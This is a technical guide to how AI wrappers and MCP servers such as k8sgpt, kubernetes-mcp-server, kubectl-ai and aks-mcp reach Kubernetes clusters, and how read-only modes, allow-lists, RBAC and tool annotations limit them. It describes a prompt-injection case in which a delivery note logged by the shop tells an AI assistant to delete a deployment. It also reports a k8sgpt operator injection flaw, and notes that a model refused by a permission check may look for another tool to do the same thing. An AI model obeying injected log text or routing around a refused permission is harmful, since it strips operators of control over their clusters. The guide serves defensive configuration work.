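# Kubernetes MCP servers and kubectl wrappers for language models: read-only modes, allow-lists and server-side permissions

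## How a language model's request reaches a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs software across a group of machines, restarts it when it fails and replaces it when its owners release a new version. Engineers have mostly operated it by typing commands, but many now ask a language model instead. A model only produces text, so a program called a wrapper has to turn that text into requests that Kubernetes can carry out. Some wrappers are command-line assistants, such as k8sgpt and kubectl-ai. Others are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems.

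Wrappers have settings that limit what a model can do, such as allowing only reads or only a list of approved commands. Kubernetes also has its own permissions, which apply to every request, whichever program sent it. These limits act at different points between the model and the machines, and how much protection each gives depends a good deal on where it acts.

For example, the operator of an online shop that runs on Kubernetes might ask a model why the deployment "checkout" in the namespace "shop" keeps restarting. The model would list the pods, read a log and propose a restart.

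### Clusters, pods, deployments and namespaces

A cluster is a set of machines, called nodes, that Kubernetes manages as one system. Programs run on it in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. A pod is one or more containers that share storage and a network. Kubernetes' *Pods* describes it as the smallest unit users can create and manage.

Kubernetes never moves a pod from a failed node to a healthy one; a near-identical pod replaces it, as Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* explains. People therefore seldom create pods by hand. They write a deployment, an object that records what should run and in how many copies, and a controller inside the cluster adds or removes pods to match. The pods take their names from the deployment, according to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, so a pod of "checkout" might be called `checkout-6c9d7b4f58-m2xkq`.

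A namespace is a division of the cluster with its own set of names. Two teams can each have a deployment named "checkout" if they work in different namespaces. Some objects, such as nodes, belong to the whole cluster rather than to any namespace.

When a container exits, an agent on the node restarts it. If the container keeps crashing, the agent waits 10 seconds before the next attempt, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes. The delay resets after the container has run for ten minutes without problems. During the waits, `kubectl get pods` shows the status `CrashLoopBackOff`, although the pod's formal phase can still be "Running". The cause may be an application error, a missing setting, too little memory or a failed health check. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the container's log is often the most direct way to find the cause, so a model asked why a pod keeps restarting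 has reason to read it.

### kubectl and the kubeconfig file

The API server receives every request to read or change these objects. People usually reach it through kubectl, the standard command-line program for Kubernetes. To send a request, kubectl needs the cluster's address and a credential, which is a token or certificate that identifies the requester. It reads both from a kubeconfig file, by default `config` in the `.kube` folder of the user's home directory.

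One kubeconfig file can describe several clusters and several users. Kubernetes' *Configure Access to Multiple Clusters* defines a context as a triple of cluster, user and namespace, and kubectl works with whichever context is current. The shop's operator might have this one:

```yaml
contexts:
- name: shop-support
  context:
    cluster: production
    user: support
    namespace: shop
```

With this context, kubectl contacts the production cluster, presents the credential of the user "support" and uses the namespace "shop" unless the command names another. The namespace in a context is only a default and doesn't restrict access, so the same credential works in every namespace where the cluster grants it permissions.

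A wrapper on the operator's own computer can read the operator's kubeconfig file. It then has all the operator's permissions, which for an administrator can cover the whole cluster. Red Hat's *Kubernetes MCP server* (2025) recommends a separate identity for the wrapper. The guide shows how to create a service account (an identity for a program), give it read access, issue it a token that expires after two hours, and write that token to a separate kubeconfig file.

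### From a command to an HTTP request

Kubectl translates commands into HTTP requests, the same kind that a web browser sends, and sends these to the API server. Each request has an HTTP method, such as GET or PATCH, and a path that gives the namespace, the type of object and often the name of one object. Kubernetes calls a type of object a resource. Pods, deployments and secrets (objects that hold passwords and keys) are all resources.

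The API server uses the request's method and path to determine a verb, the action for which the sender needs permission. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, POST becomes create, PUT becomes update, PATCH becomes patch, and DELETE becomes delete for one object or deletecollection for many. GET becomes get for a single object, list for a collection, or watch when the client asks for a running stream of changes. The three steps of the "checkout" case map to verbs as follows.

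| Step | kubectl command | Main HTTP request | Verb and resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the pods | `kubectl get pods -n shop` | `GET /api/v1/namespaces/shop/pods` | list, pods |
| Read a log | `kubectl logs checkout-6c9d7b4f58-m2xkq -n shop` | `GET /api/v1/namespaces/shop/pods/checkout-6c9d7b4f58-m2xkq/log` | get, pods/log |
| Restart | `kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout -n shop` | `PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/checkout` | patch, deployments |

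The words in the command do not match the verbs in the last column. `kubectl get pods` needs the verb `list`, and "logs" and "rollout" are not API verbs. A log is a subresource, a part of a pod with its own path, so an administrator can let someone see pods without letting them read logs. A wrapper that filters commands by their wording therefore uses different terms from the API server, which checks each request's verb and resource.

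The verbs get, list and watch can all return the full contents of an object, although their names suggest different degrees of access. The Kubernetes documentation warns that anyone with permission to list secrets can read the data inside them.

Kubernetes has no "restart" verb, so `kubectl rollout restart` modifies the deployment instead. The blog post *Rollout Restart Kubernetes Deployment from Java using YAKC* reproduces the relevant lines of kubectl's source code. The command writes the current time into an annotation (free-form metadata) on the deployment's pod template, which is the pattern for new pods. Any change to that template makes the deployment replace its pods. Deleting the pods would have a similar effect, because the deployment would create others, but it would need the verb `delete` on pods instead of `patch` on deployments.

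### What the API server checks

According to the Kubernetes documentation on API access, a request passes through several stages in a fixed order. First, the client and the API server establish an encrypted connection. The server then authenticates the request by examining the credential and deriving a username from it, and often group memberships too. If authentication fails, the server rejects the request with HTTP status 401.

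The server then checks whether the request is authorized by comparing the user, verb, resource, namespace and a few similar attributes with the cluster's policies. Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators grant each identity permission to use certain verbs on certain resources. The server denies access by default, so a request that no policy allows gets status 403.

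Kubernetes authorizes requests using a fixed list of attributes, which does not include the program that sent the request. OKD, the community distribution of Kubernetes behind Red Hat's OpenShift, documents an MCP server that adds a marker to its requests so that administrators can later find an AI agent's activity in the audit logs. Authorization does not consider this marker, so Kubernetes makes the same decision whether a model or a person sends a request with a given credential.

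Authorization also does not take the body of the request into account. Restarting the deployment "checkout" and switching it to different software are both patches to that deployment, so authorization rules cannot allow one and block the other. Admission control, the last set of checks, can do this because its software modules inspect the object itself and can alter or reject it. Admission applies to requests that create, modify or delete an object or open a connection to one, but not to plain reads. In the "checkout" example, only the restart goes through admission, and no admission rule can block a log read that authorization has allowed. Once a change has passed admission, the server validates it and writes it to the cluster's store.

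### Tool calling and the Model Context Protocol

Tool calling lets a model's text trigger actions. The application that runs the conversation gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and its parameters. To use one, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and parameter values. The application calls the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. This can repeat many times before the model answers the user.

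MCP standardizes the exchange between the application, which acts as the client, and the program that holds the tools, the MCP server. Two of its messages matter for access to a cluster. With `tools/list` the client asks what the server offers. The reply gives each tool's name, a description and a schema of its parameters, and may attach annotations, labels that describe how the tool behaves. With `tools/call` the client asks the server to run a tool. For the first step of the example, the core of the message would be:

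```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_pods",
    "arguments": { "namespace": "shop" }
  }
}
```

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows the list of tools to depend on the caller's authorization, so a server can show fewer tools to a caller with fewer rights. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and clients differ in how often they prompt the user for approval.

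Versions of MCP before July 2026 opened with a handshake and could keep a session. In the version released that month, each request stands alone and carries its own protocol version and client details (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Installed systems take time to adopt the change, and OKD's instructions still begin with the old handshake. Both the old and new versions have `tools/list` and `tools/call`. A wrapper that does not use MCP lacks these messages but must still define its tools for the model and run the calls the model returns.

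### The "checkout" question from end to end

Suppose the operator's application connects to an MCP server with three tools, `list_pods`, `get_pod_log` and `restart_deployment`. The application fetches the list of tools with `tools/list` and passes it to the model along with the operator's question. The model responds with a call to `list_pods` for "shop", and the application sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request.

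The wrapper checks the call against its own settings. If they permit it, the wrapper builds the HTTP request and attaches the credential from its kubeconfig file. Some wrappers run kubectl to do this, but the server in Red Hat's guide calls the API directly and does not need kubectl. The API server authenticates the credential as "support", confirms that "support" may list pods in "shop", and returns the list. The wrapper passes the result to the application as text for the model, showing that one pod of "checkout" has restarted fourteen times.

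The second call follows the same path and returns the pod's log, which ends with a refused connection to the shop's database. The model reports this to the operator and proposes a restart because, if the database has recovered, new pods will start immediately instead of waiting up to five minutes. The proposal itself changes nothing in the cluster. If the operator agrees, the model calls `restart_deployment`, the wrapper sends the patch, and the request goes through authentication, authorization and admission before the deployment begins to replace its pods.

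The wrapper and the API server can each block a request. The wrapper can leave `restart_deployment` out of its tool list, or offer the tool and reject the call. The API server can reject the HTTP request that the wrapper sends. A call that the wrapper blocks never reaches the cluster, so it doesn't appear in the cluster's audit log.

The two refusals can look much alike to the model. The Model Context Protocol specification treats a failed API request as a tool result with an error flag, and it recommends that clients show such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This helps when the model has misspelled a namespace, but after a permission refusal it may also lead the model to look for another tool that does the same thing.

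### Prompt injection

The model reads other text besides the operator's question, such as logs. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows something in that text as if it were an instruction. Logs can easily contain such text because applications routinely record what outsiders send them.

Suppose "checkout" logs the customer's delivery note whenever an order fails. Someone places an order with a note telling an AI assistant to delete the deployment, and the order fails. This person has no credential for the cluster and no connection to it, but when the operator asks about the restarts days later, the wrapper fetches the log and the model receives the note along with the operator's question. Developers train models to treat such text as data rather than instructions, but the training doesn't always work. OKD lists prompt injection among the risks of its MCP server and recommends placing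 a gateway in front of the server to screen traffic for it.

If the model does follow the note, it produces an ordinary, well-formed tool call, and the wrapper attaches the same valid credential as before. Neither the wrapper's settings nor the API server's policies depend on why a call was made, so "checkout" is deleted only if the wrapper offers deletion and "support" has permission to delete deployments in "shop".

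## What the tools let a model do: fixed diagnostics, typed tools and whole commands

Wrappers differ in how much of each request the model writes. In a fixed diagnostic, the developers decide what the program reads and what counts as a fault, and the model only explains the findings. A typed tool carries out one operation, such as listing pods, and the model fills in named parameters such as the namespace. A command tool accepts a whole kubectl command line, so the model chooses the operation, the target and every option.

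K8sgpt began with fixed diagnostics, kubernetes-mcp-server offers typed tools, and kubectl-ai has the model write commands. Most of these products now mix the designs to some degree, so administrators have to check the installed version's tool list to see what a model can do.

### k8sgpt's analyzers

K8sgpt is a command-line program with a set of analyzers, each of which is ordinary code that reads one type of object from the API server and checks it for known faults. One analyzer checks services, which are stable network addresses for groups of pods, and reports any service that has no pods behind it. Palark's *K8sGPT for Kubernetes troubleshooting* shows k8sgpt finding such a service with no model connected and printing the label that the service uses to select its pods.

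Users select analyzers with filters and can add their own. The built-in set also changes between releases. According to NewReleases' *github k8sgpt-ai/k8sgpt v0.4.32* (2026), version 0.4.32 added an analyzer for DaemonSets, which run a copy of a pod on each node, and improved the check for unused ConfigMaps, which hold settings.

With the `--explain` option, k8sgpt sends its findings to a model and prints the model's explanation. The model has no tools in this mode, so text that an attacker planted in an event message could distort the explanation, but any harm would depend on a person following bad advice.

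The findings can be sensitive. Cloud Native Now's *K8sGPT and the Guardrails for AI-Assisted Kubernetes Troubleshooting* points out that namespace names, pod names, labels and event messages can reveal a company's internal architecture. It advises platform teams to decide which model providers they allow and when a local model is more appropriate. K8sGPT has an `--anonymize` option, which replaces object names and labels with placeholders before sending the data and restores them in the reply. The project does not mask event messages because it cannot know in advance what they contain, so a name inside an error message may still reach the provider.

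### The tools k8sgpt adds in MCP mode

K8sgpt can also run as an MCP server. An early reference, K8sGPT's *MCP Server*, listed only three commands: one to run an analysis, one to report the server's status and one to shut it down. Newer documentation from K8sGPT lists twelve tools:

- `analyze` runs the analyzers, and `cluster-info` gives the cluster's version and basic details.
- `list-resources`, `get-resource` and `list-namespaces` read objects.
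- `get-logs` and `list-events` fetch logs and events.
- `list-filters`, `add-filters` and `remove-filters` show or change which analyzers are active.
- `list-integrations` shows connections to other products, such as the monitoring system Prometheus.
- `config` changes k8sgpt's own settings, including custom analyzers and its cache.

The typed tools for reading objects and logs give the model access to much more information than the analyzers do. `list-resources` accepts fourteen types of object, including secrets and ConfigMaps. The model chooses which objects to read, and their contents go directly to the application that hosts the model. The documentation lists no anonymization parameter for `analyze`, `get-resource` or `get-logs`.

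If the application's model calls `analyze` and requests explanations, k8sgpt queries its own configured model and includes that model's text in the result. The company then has two providers to consider when it decides where cluster data may go.

None of the twelve tools creates, changes or deletes an object in the cluster. `remove-filters` can still affect a diagnosis, because later analyses skip the checks it turns off.

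### What k8sgpt's operator can change

A description of k8sgpt as read-only by design fits the command-line program and its MCP tools. It does not fit the k8sgpt operator, a separate program that runs inside the cluster. (In Kubernetes, an operator is software that manages something automatically, which has nothing to do with the human operator of the online shop.)

RBAC Atlas, a catalogue of the permissions that Kubernetes packages request, covers version 0.2.4 of this operator. In that version, the operator's main identity can get, list, watch, create, update, patch and delete every type of resource across the cluster. It can therefore read all secrets, open a session in any pod and change RBAC rules, and RBAC Atlas rates these permissions critical. Later versions may request different permissions, and NewReleases' *artifacthub helm/k8sgpt/k8sgpt-operator 0.0.25* (2023), a release-tracking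 page, lists versions up to 0.2.24. An administrator should therefore read the role in the package before installing it.

The operator needs some write access for a feature called auto-remediation, in which it repairs faults itself. K8sGPT's *Auto Remediation* describes it as an alpha feature, off by default and not ready for production. An administrator turns it on in the operator's configuration and lists the types of object it may repair. The process then runs as follows:

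1. The operator goes through the analyzers' findings and selects those that concern a permitted type.
2. For each one it creates an object called a Mutation, which records the intended change.
3. It compares the proposed version of the faulty object with the original and calculates how similar they are.
4. If the similarity is above a threshold, such as 90, it applies the change as a patch.
5. It watches whether the finding disappears.

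The documented process has no step at which a person approves the patch, and automatic rollback was still on the developers' to-do list when they wrote the description. The similarity threshold keeps the model from rewriting an object wholesale, but it gives only limited protection because a small edit can have a large effect. For example, changing a single line can replace the software that a deployment runs.

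The feature was still in use in 2026. GitLab's *k8sGPT has Prompt Injection through its k8sGPT-Operator* (2026) reports that the remediation code turned the model's output directly into a deployment without validating it against the original deployment. Mondoo's *GHSA-rp7v-4384-hfrp* rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and lists 0.4.32 as the fixed version. Current versions of k8sgpt can therefore change a cluster if someone has installed the operator and enabled remediation.

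### Typed tools in kubernetes-mcp-server

Kubernetes-mcp-server, the server in Red Hat's guide, calls the Kubernetes API directly. Its README, reproduced in Claude Marketplaces' *Kubernetes Mcp Server*, lists twelve toolsets that an administrator can switch on or off.

Two toolsets are on by default: "config", which has three tools for viewing the kubeconfig file, and "core", which has twenty for working with the cluster. The optional toolsets cover more specialized software, such as Helm (a package manager for Kubernetes), Tekton (which runs build pipelines) and KubeVirt (which runs virtual machines). An earlier edition of Kubernetes MCP Server's *Configuration Reference* lists Helm as on by default too, so the same configuration file can give a model different tools after an upgrade. Naming the wanted toolsets explicitly avoids this.

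Many of the core tools are narrow. `pods_list_in_namespace` requires a namespace and returns the pods in it, and `pods_log` returns the last 100 lines of a pod's log unless the model asks for a different number. The generic resource tools are far broader:

| Tool | What the model supplies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `resources_list` | API version and kind of object | Lists all objects of that kind |
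| `resources_get` | API version, kind and name | Returns one object |
| `resources_create_or_update` | A complete description of an object | Creates the object or changes it |
| `resources_delete` | API version, kind and name | Deletes the object |
| `resources_scale` | API version, kind, name and optionally a number | Shows the number of copies, or changes it if the model gives a number |

These tools work on any type of object in the cluster, including types added by other software. They overlap with the narrow tools because a pod is also a resource, so OKD's example of a configuration without deletion disables both `pods_delete` and `resources_delete`. Another complication is that `resources_scale` either reads or writes, depending on whether the model sets one optional parameter.

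Two other core tools accept input that the server's developers cannot foresee. `pods_exec` runs a command inside a container, and `pods_run` starts a pod from any container image the model names. The parameters of `pods_exec` are well defined (a pod, a namespace and a list of words that make up the command), but the command can be anything the container can run. In the shop's "checkout" pods, a command could read the application's files or use its database connection. The API server checks whether the caller may open such a session, but RBAC does not limit what the command does inside the container.

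If the kubeconfig file describes several clusters, most tools also get a `context` parameter by default. The model can then choose the cluster as well as the namespace, so a question about a test system could lead to a request to the production cluster. A kubeconfig file with a single context removes that choice.

Paras Patel and Suyog Sonwalkar's similarly named mcp-server-kubernetes, which Glama's *MCP Server Kubernetes* documents, is also a typed server. It needs kubectl on the same machine and runs it for most operations. Its tools are named after kubectl commands, such as `kubectl_get`, `kubectl_logs` and `kubectl_rollout`. Another tool, `kubectl_generic`, makes it partly a command server too. That tool executes any kubectl command, so the server's non-destructive mode removes it.

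### Whole commands in kubectl-ai and Microsoft's servers

Kubectl-ai is a command-line assistant from Google Cloud's engineers. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the model writes commands, which kubectl-ai runs. It uses Google's Gemini by default, but also works with other companies' models and with models on the user's machine. By default it allows the model up to 20 rounds of work per request, and it asks for confirmation before running commands that modify resources.

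Google Cloud's *kubectl-ai* lists `kubectl` and `bash` among its built-in tools. Because `bash` is a general command shell, the model can also reach the files, programs and network connections of the machine where kubectl-ai runs. RBAC applies to a shell command only when the command contacts the API server. Users can define more tools in a configuration file.

Kubectl-ai has three modes of operation:

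- As an assistant, it runs the conversation with the model and executes the commands itself.
- As an MCP client, it also connects to other MCP servers and offers their tools to its model.
- As an MCP server, it offers its kubectl tools to another application, such as a code editor, whose model then writes the commands.

Kubectl-ai can run its client and server modes together. It then collects tools from other MCP servers and passes them on with its own, so an application that connects to it for Kubernetes may also receive tools for files, web search or databases. An administrator who reviews only kubectl-ai's built-in tools would miss these.

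Sertaç Özercan's older kubectl-ai project is unrelated to Google's program of the same name, although users can start either one by typing `kubectl ai`. Özercan's is a kubectl plugin that asks a model to write Kubernetes manifests and applies them after the user agrees. Instructions and security advice for one project do not apply to the other.

Microsoft publishes two MCP servers with a command tool named `call_kubectl`. The first, mcp-kubernetes, works with any cluster, and the second, aks-mcp, is for Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), Microsoft's hosted version of Kubernetes. The model writes the full command in mcp-kubernetes, such as `kubectl get pods -n shop`, but leaves out the word `kubectl` in aks-mcp. Both servers check each command against an access level, which is read-only unless an administrator changes it.

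Aks-mcp has a second command tool, `call_az`, for Azure's command-line program. Microsoft's *Connect your Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) cluster to AI agents* specifies that `call_az` commands must be simple, without pipes, redirects or semicolons. These requests go to Azure, which has its own permissions, so an administrator has to set both Azure's permissions and the cluster's to limit the server fully. The server also has typed tools for areas such as network settings, diagnostics and monitoring data.

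### The "checkout" request in each design

The shop's operator wants to know why "checkout" keeps restarting and, once the cause is clear, to restart it. With k8sgpt's MCP server, the model could begin with an analysis of the pods in "shop":

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "analyze",
    "arguments": { "namespace": "shop", "filters": "Pod" }
  }
}
```

K8sgpt would report the crashing pod without the model having to choose where to look. With the other servers, the model has to list the pods and identify the problem in the output.

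| Step | k8sgpt | kubernetes-mcp-server | mcp-kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the failing pod | `analyze` | `pods_list_in_namespace` | `kubectl get pods -n shop` |
| Read the log from before the crash | `get-logs` with `previous` | `pods_log` with `previous` | `kubectl logs checkout-6c9d7b4f58-m2xkq -n shop --previous` |
| Restart the deployment | No tool | `resources_get`, then `resources_create_or_update` | `kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout -n shop` |

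The "previous" option matters after a crash because the new container starts with an empty log, and the error that explains the failure is in the old container's log.

K8sgpt has no tool for the last step, the restart, so the model can only recommend it and the operator has to carry it out. With the command tool, the model can do the restart with one short command.

Kubernetes-mcp-server has no restart tool among its core tools, but the model can restart the "checkout" deployment by fetching its description with `resources_get`, editing the annotation that triggers a restart, and sending the whole description back. The model must reproduce every other setting correctly. If it changes a memory limit by mistake, the server applies that change too, and any field it leaves out disappears if the same tool set it earlier. Alternatively, the model can delete the failing pod with `pods_delete`.

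The example shows that typed tools are not always the narrower choice. A dedicated restart tool would take only a namespace and a name, like the imaginary `restart_deployment`. Without one, an administrator who wants to let the model restart a deployment has to enable a tool that can rewrite the whole deployment. The `kubectl_rollout` tool in mcp-server-kubernetes is closer to a dedicated restart tool because it only manages rollouts.

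### What each design makes easy to restrict

K8sGPT's MCP server has no tools that change the cluster, so the main concern is what the model can read. The `get-resource` tool returns both pods and secrets, with the object type set by a parameter. K8sGPT's MCP documentation does not list a setting that removes individual tools or object types. An administrator can exclude secrets by giving K8sGPT a kubeconfig file whose identity has no permission to read them.

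Typed tools work well for restricting which operations a model can perform. If the administrator removes `pods_exec` from the list, the model can no longer run commands inside existing containers. It could still start new containers with commands it chooses if the server offers `pods_run` or `resources_create_or_update`, so a ban on running commands has to cover those tools too. The namespace is usually a separate parameter, which a program can compare with a list of permitted names. Some tools instead take a complete object description, which the server has to parse before it can check the type and namespace.

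With a command tool, one string contains the operation, the type of object, the namespace and any options. The wrapper has to interpret that string exactly as kubectl would, or it may approve one operation while kubectl performs another. Sometimes the string doesn't show what will change. For example, `kubectl apply -f deployment.yaml`, which appears in Microsoft's documentation, applies whatever is in the file.

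The design also affects approval prompts. Some applications let a user approve a tool once and use it without further prompts. That is reasonable for `pods_list`, which only lists pods. For a command tool with write access, one approval would cover both `get` and `delete`, unless the application or the wrapper also checks each command.

### How much context the descriptions use

The tool list takes up part of the model's context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Kubernetes-mcp-server's tools use a lot of this space. The description of `pods_list` and its parameters is more than 1,000 characters long and includes a warning that `CrashLoopBackOff` is not a pod phase, so it cannot be used as a filter. The default toolsets contain 23 tools, and the developers recommend enabling only the toolsets a task needs, partly because models choose more accurately from a shorter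 list.

A command tool can manage with much less, because models already know kubectl's syntax from their training. An earlier release of Microsoft's mcp-kubernetes, described in pkg.go.dev's *mcp-kubernetes*, had separate tools for individual kubectl commands, such as `kubectl_patch` and `kubectl_drain`. According to the current README, reproduced on mcpservers.org as *Kubernetes*, the default is now a single `call_kubectl` tool, which uses less context. A setting brings back an intermediate version with six or seven tools, although each still takes some of its arguments as free text.

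Merging the tools saves context by shortening the list, but it can make access harder to restrict, because the difference between reading and deleting is then in the text of the command rather than the tool's name. An administrator can both save context and restrict access by enabling only a few typed tools, such as those for listing pods, reading logs and viewing events. These would be enough for the diagnostic part of the "checkout" request.

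### Who maintains the projects

K8sgpt is a community project in the Sandbox, the entry level for young projects at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes. Horovits (2024) reported that k8sgpt had 30 to 40 contributors and no company behind it. OSV's *CLEANSTART-2026-DW05518* (2026) shows that version 0.4.33 was available by July 2026.

Marc Nuri, an engineer at Red Hat, started kubernetes-mcp-server, which now belongs to the "containers" organization on GitHub, as he announced in *Kubernetes MCP Server Joins the Containers Organization!* Red Hat bases its own server for OpenShift on it. That product was a developer preview in September 2025 and has since moved to technology preview, a later stage that still lacks full production support. Version 0.0.58 of the community server, on the Python package site PyPI, accepted most settings as command-line options, but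 the current version requires a configuration file or environment variables, according to its README. Older guides that add an option such as `--read-only` to the start command therefore no longer match the current version.

Kubectl-ai is in Google Cloud's GitHub organization, but its README states that it is not an officially supported Google product and that Google's reward program for open-source vulnerabilities does not cover it. Google separately runs a hosted MCP server for its Kubernetes service, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*.

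Microsoft's AKS team released aks-mcp as open source in August 2025 and maintains it. Ahluwalia's *Announcing the AKS-MCP Server* lists "speed over perfection" among the team's principles, explaining that the technology was changing quickly. Version 0.0.12, for example, replaced the option that selects additional tools and turned on more tools by default, according to NewReleases' *github Azure/aks-mcp v0.0.12*. An administrator who upgrades one of these servers should compare the new tool list with the old one before connecting a model to the server.

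## What read-only and non-destructive modes permit

Most wrappers have a read-only mode, and some also have a looser mode called non-destructive. Each project decides which tools each mode allows, so the same name can cover different permissions. One server's non-destructive mode lets a model restart a deployment, while another's blocks the restart.

### Three meanings of "read-only"

Someone who describes a mode as read-only may mean any of three things:

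- The wrapper sends only requests with the verbs get, list and watch.
- Nothing in the cluster changes.
- The model receives nothing confidential.

The first two usually agree, except in a few cases such as pod execution and proxy connections. The table shows four operations that meet some of these conditions but not others.

| Operation | Verb and resource | Only reading verbs? | Cluster unchanged? | Nothing confidential? |
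|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a Secret | get, secrets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read a pod's log | get, pods/log | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the application logs |
| Ask whether an action is allowed | create, selfsubjectaccessreviews | No | Yes | Yes, apart from the permissions themselves |
| Try a change as a server-side dry run | create, update or patch, on the object's type | No | Yes | Depends on the object |

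The third operation is a permission query. The command `kubectl auth can-i` checks with the API server whether the current credential may perform an action. Kubectl sends the query as a create request, but the API server stores nothing. Google's hosted server offers a similar tool, `check_k8s_auth`, which Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* compares to the kubectl command. A model could use it to check whether "support" may patch deployments before proposing a restart. A filter that allowed only read verbs would block the query, although it is harmless.

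In a server-side dry run, the API server checks a proposed change and returns the resulting object but does not save it. `kubectl diff` uses a dry run to show what applying a file would change and, according to the Kubernetes documentation, needs permission to patch, create and update. Kubernetes has no separate permission for dry runs, so anyone who can do a dry run of a change can also make the change.

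Wrappers differ in how they classify dry runs. An early version of Microsoft's mcp-kubernetes, documented on pkg.go.dev, counted `kubectl_diff` as a read-only tool, which fits the second meaning. The API server would still reject the tool's requests if the wrapper's credential allowed only read verbs. pkg.go.dev's *kubeaid-mcp* (2026) describes a server whose read tools use only non-mutating verbs. Its dry-run option belongs to the write tools, so the model can't use it in read-only mode.

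### Confidential data in read-only modes

Most read-only modes restrict changes but leave the protection of confidential data to other settings. The configuration reference for Kubernetes MCP Server labels `read_only = true` "production-safe", but blocking Secrets requires a separate setting, `denied_resources`. Red Hat warns that its OpenShift version has no internal mechanism for redacting personal or other data. The community server's README mentions 28 patterns for removing passwords, tokens and similar data, but these apply to the diagnostic messages that the server sends to the client, not to the pod logs that the model requests.

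The other typed server, mcp-server-kubernetes, masks the values in the output of `kubectl get secrets`. According to its README, reproduced on Glama, the masking does not affect logs. Suppose "checkout" logs its full database address, including the password, whenever a connection fails. The model would then receive the password during an ordinary diagnosis, and so would the company that runs the model.

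Amazon's server for EKS, its hosted version of Kubernetes, has separate options for changes and sensitive data. The option `--allow-write` enables changes and is off by default, according to AWS Labs' *EKS MCP Server*. Logs and events require `--allow-sensitive-data-access`, according to AWS Labs' *awslabs.eks-mcp-server*, and the tool description that PolicyLayer reproduces requires the same option for Secrets. In AWS Samples' *Self Hosted Setup*, read-only mode means leaving out both options.

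That mode comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but it makes diagnosis harder because the model could not read the log that shows the refused database connection or the events for the failing pod. An administrator who adds the second option to make logs available also lifts the wrapper's restriction on Secrets, although the cluster's own permissions can still withhold Secrets.

The `--allow-write` option also controls some changes outside the cluster. It affects tools such as `manage_eks_stacks`, which works with Amazon's CloudFormation service, and `add_inline_policy`, which adds permissions to an identity in Amazon's cloud. A mode that protected only Kubernetes objects would not prevent the changes these two tools make outside the cluster.

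### The four hints in MCP

Some servers build their modes on MCP's tool annotations. The March 2025 version of the protocol introduced four that describe a tool's behaviour, each either true or false:

| Annotation | Default | Meaning when true |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool does not modify its environment |
| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool may make destructive changes; false means that it only adds things |
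| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect |
| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool may interact with outside systems, such as the web |

The MCP annotations `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that are not read-only. By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can make changes, destroy data and reach outside systems.

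`readOnlyHint` corresponds to the second meaning of "read-only", but it covers the tool's whole environment, not just the cluster. A tool that only queries permissions can carry it, even though the request uses the verb `create`. None of the four annotations indicates whether a tool returns confidential data, so a tool that reads Secrets can correctly carry `readOnlyHint: true`. In March 2026 the protocol's developers had five pending proposals for new annotations, including one named `secretHint` and one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

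The specification calls the annotations hints because a client cannot verify them. The server's developers write them, and the protocol does not prevent mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. Reviewers were troubled by this from the start, according to a March 2026 blog post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The final specification tells clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

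The maintainers still see several uses for annotations. A client can skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask the user before calling a destructive one. For example, kubeaid-mcp labels its tools so that Claude Desktop asks for approval before each risky action. A company can also base rules on annotations from servers it runs, or combine annotations with other information in a policy engine.

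Many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. The maintainers add that most clients trust a server simply because it is installed. No client they knew of showed annotations in its approval prompts.

The post also describes limits of annotations. They do not help a model resist prompt injection, because they are fixed labels that do not affect how the model reads a malicious log entry. They also cannot describe risks that arise from combining tools. For example, reading a log becomes riskier if the same session has a tool that sends messages to outsiders. If a safeguard works only when an annotation is true, the maintainers recommend enforcing it in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime instead.

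### How a setting removes tools

`kubernetes-mcp-server` filters its tools by their annotations. With `read_only = true`, it offers only tools with `readOnlyHint=true`. With `disable_destructive = true`, it removes tools with `destructiveHint=true`. `disable_destructive` has no effect when `read_only` is on.

The same developers write the annotations and the filter, so the administrator only has to trust the people who wrote the server. The annotations can still contain errors. `read_only` works as an allow-list, so it hides a tool whose developer forgot the annotation. `disable_destructive` works as a deny-list, so a tool wrongly marked `destructiveHint=false` remains available.

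The server loads its main configuration file first and then any additional files in alphabetical order, with later values replacing earlier ones. An administrator who puts `read_only = true` in the main file should therefore check that no later file sets it to false.

Mcp-server-kubernetes uses lists of tool names written into its code. Source code from February 2026, reproduced on Glama, contains three environment variables, which the program checks in this order:

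1. `ALLOWED_TOOLS` makes the server list only the tools that the administrator names.
2. `ALLOW_ONLY_READONLY_TOOLS` limits the list to seven tools: `kubectl_get`, `kubectl_describe`, `kubectl_logs`, `kubectl_context`, `explain_resource`, `list_api_resources` and `ping`.
3. `ALLOW_ONLY_NON_DESTRUCTIVE_TOOLS` removes the tools on a list of destructive ones.

The server applies only the first of these that is active. If an administrator turns on read-only mode but also includes `kubectl_delete` in `ALLOWED_TOOLS`, the server still offers `kubectl_delete`.

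One of the seven read-only tools, `kubectl_context`, can change the current context as well as show it. This does not alter any cluster, but later calls may then go to a different one.

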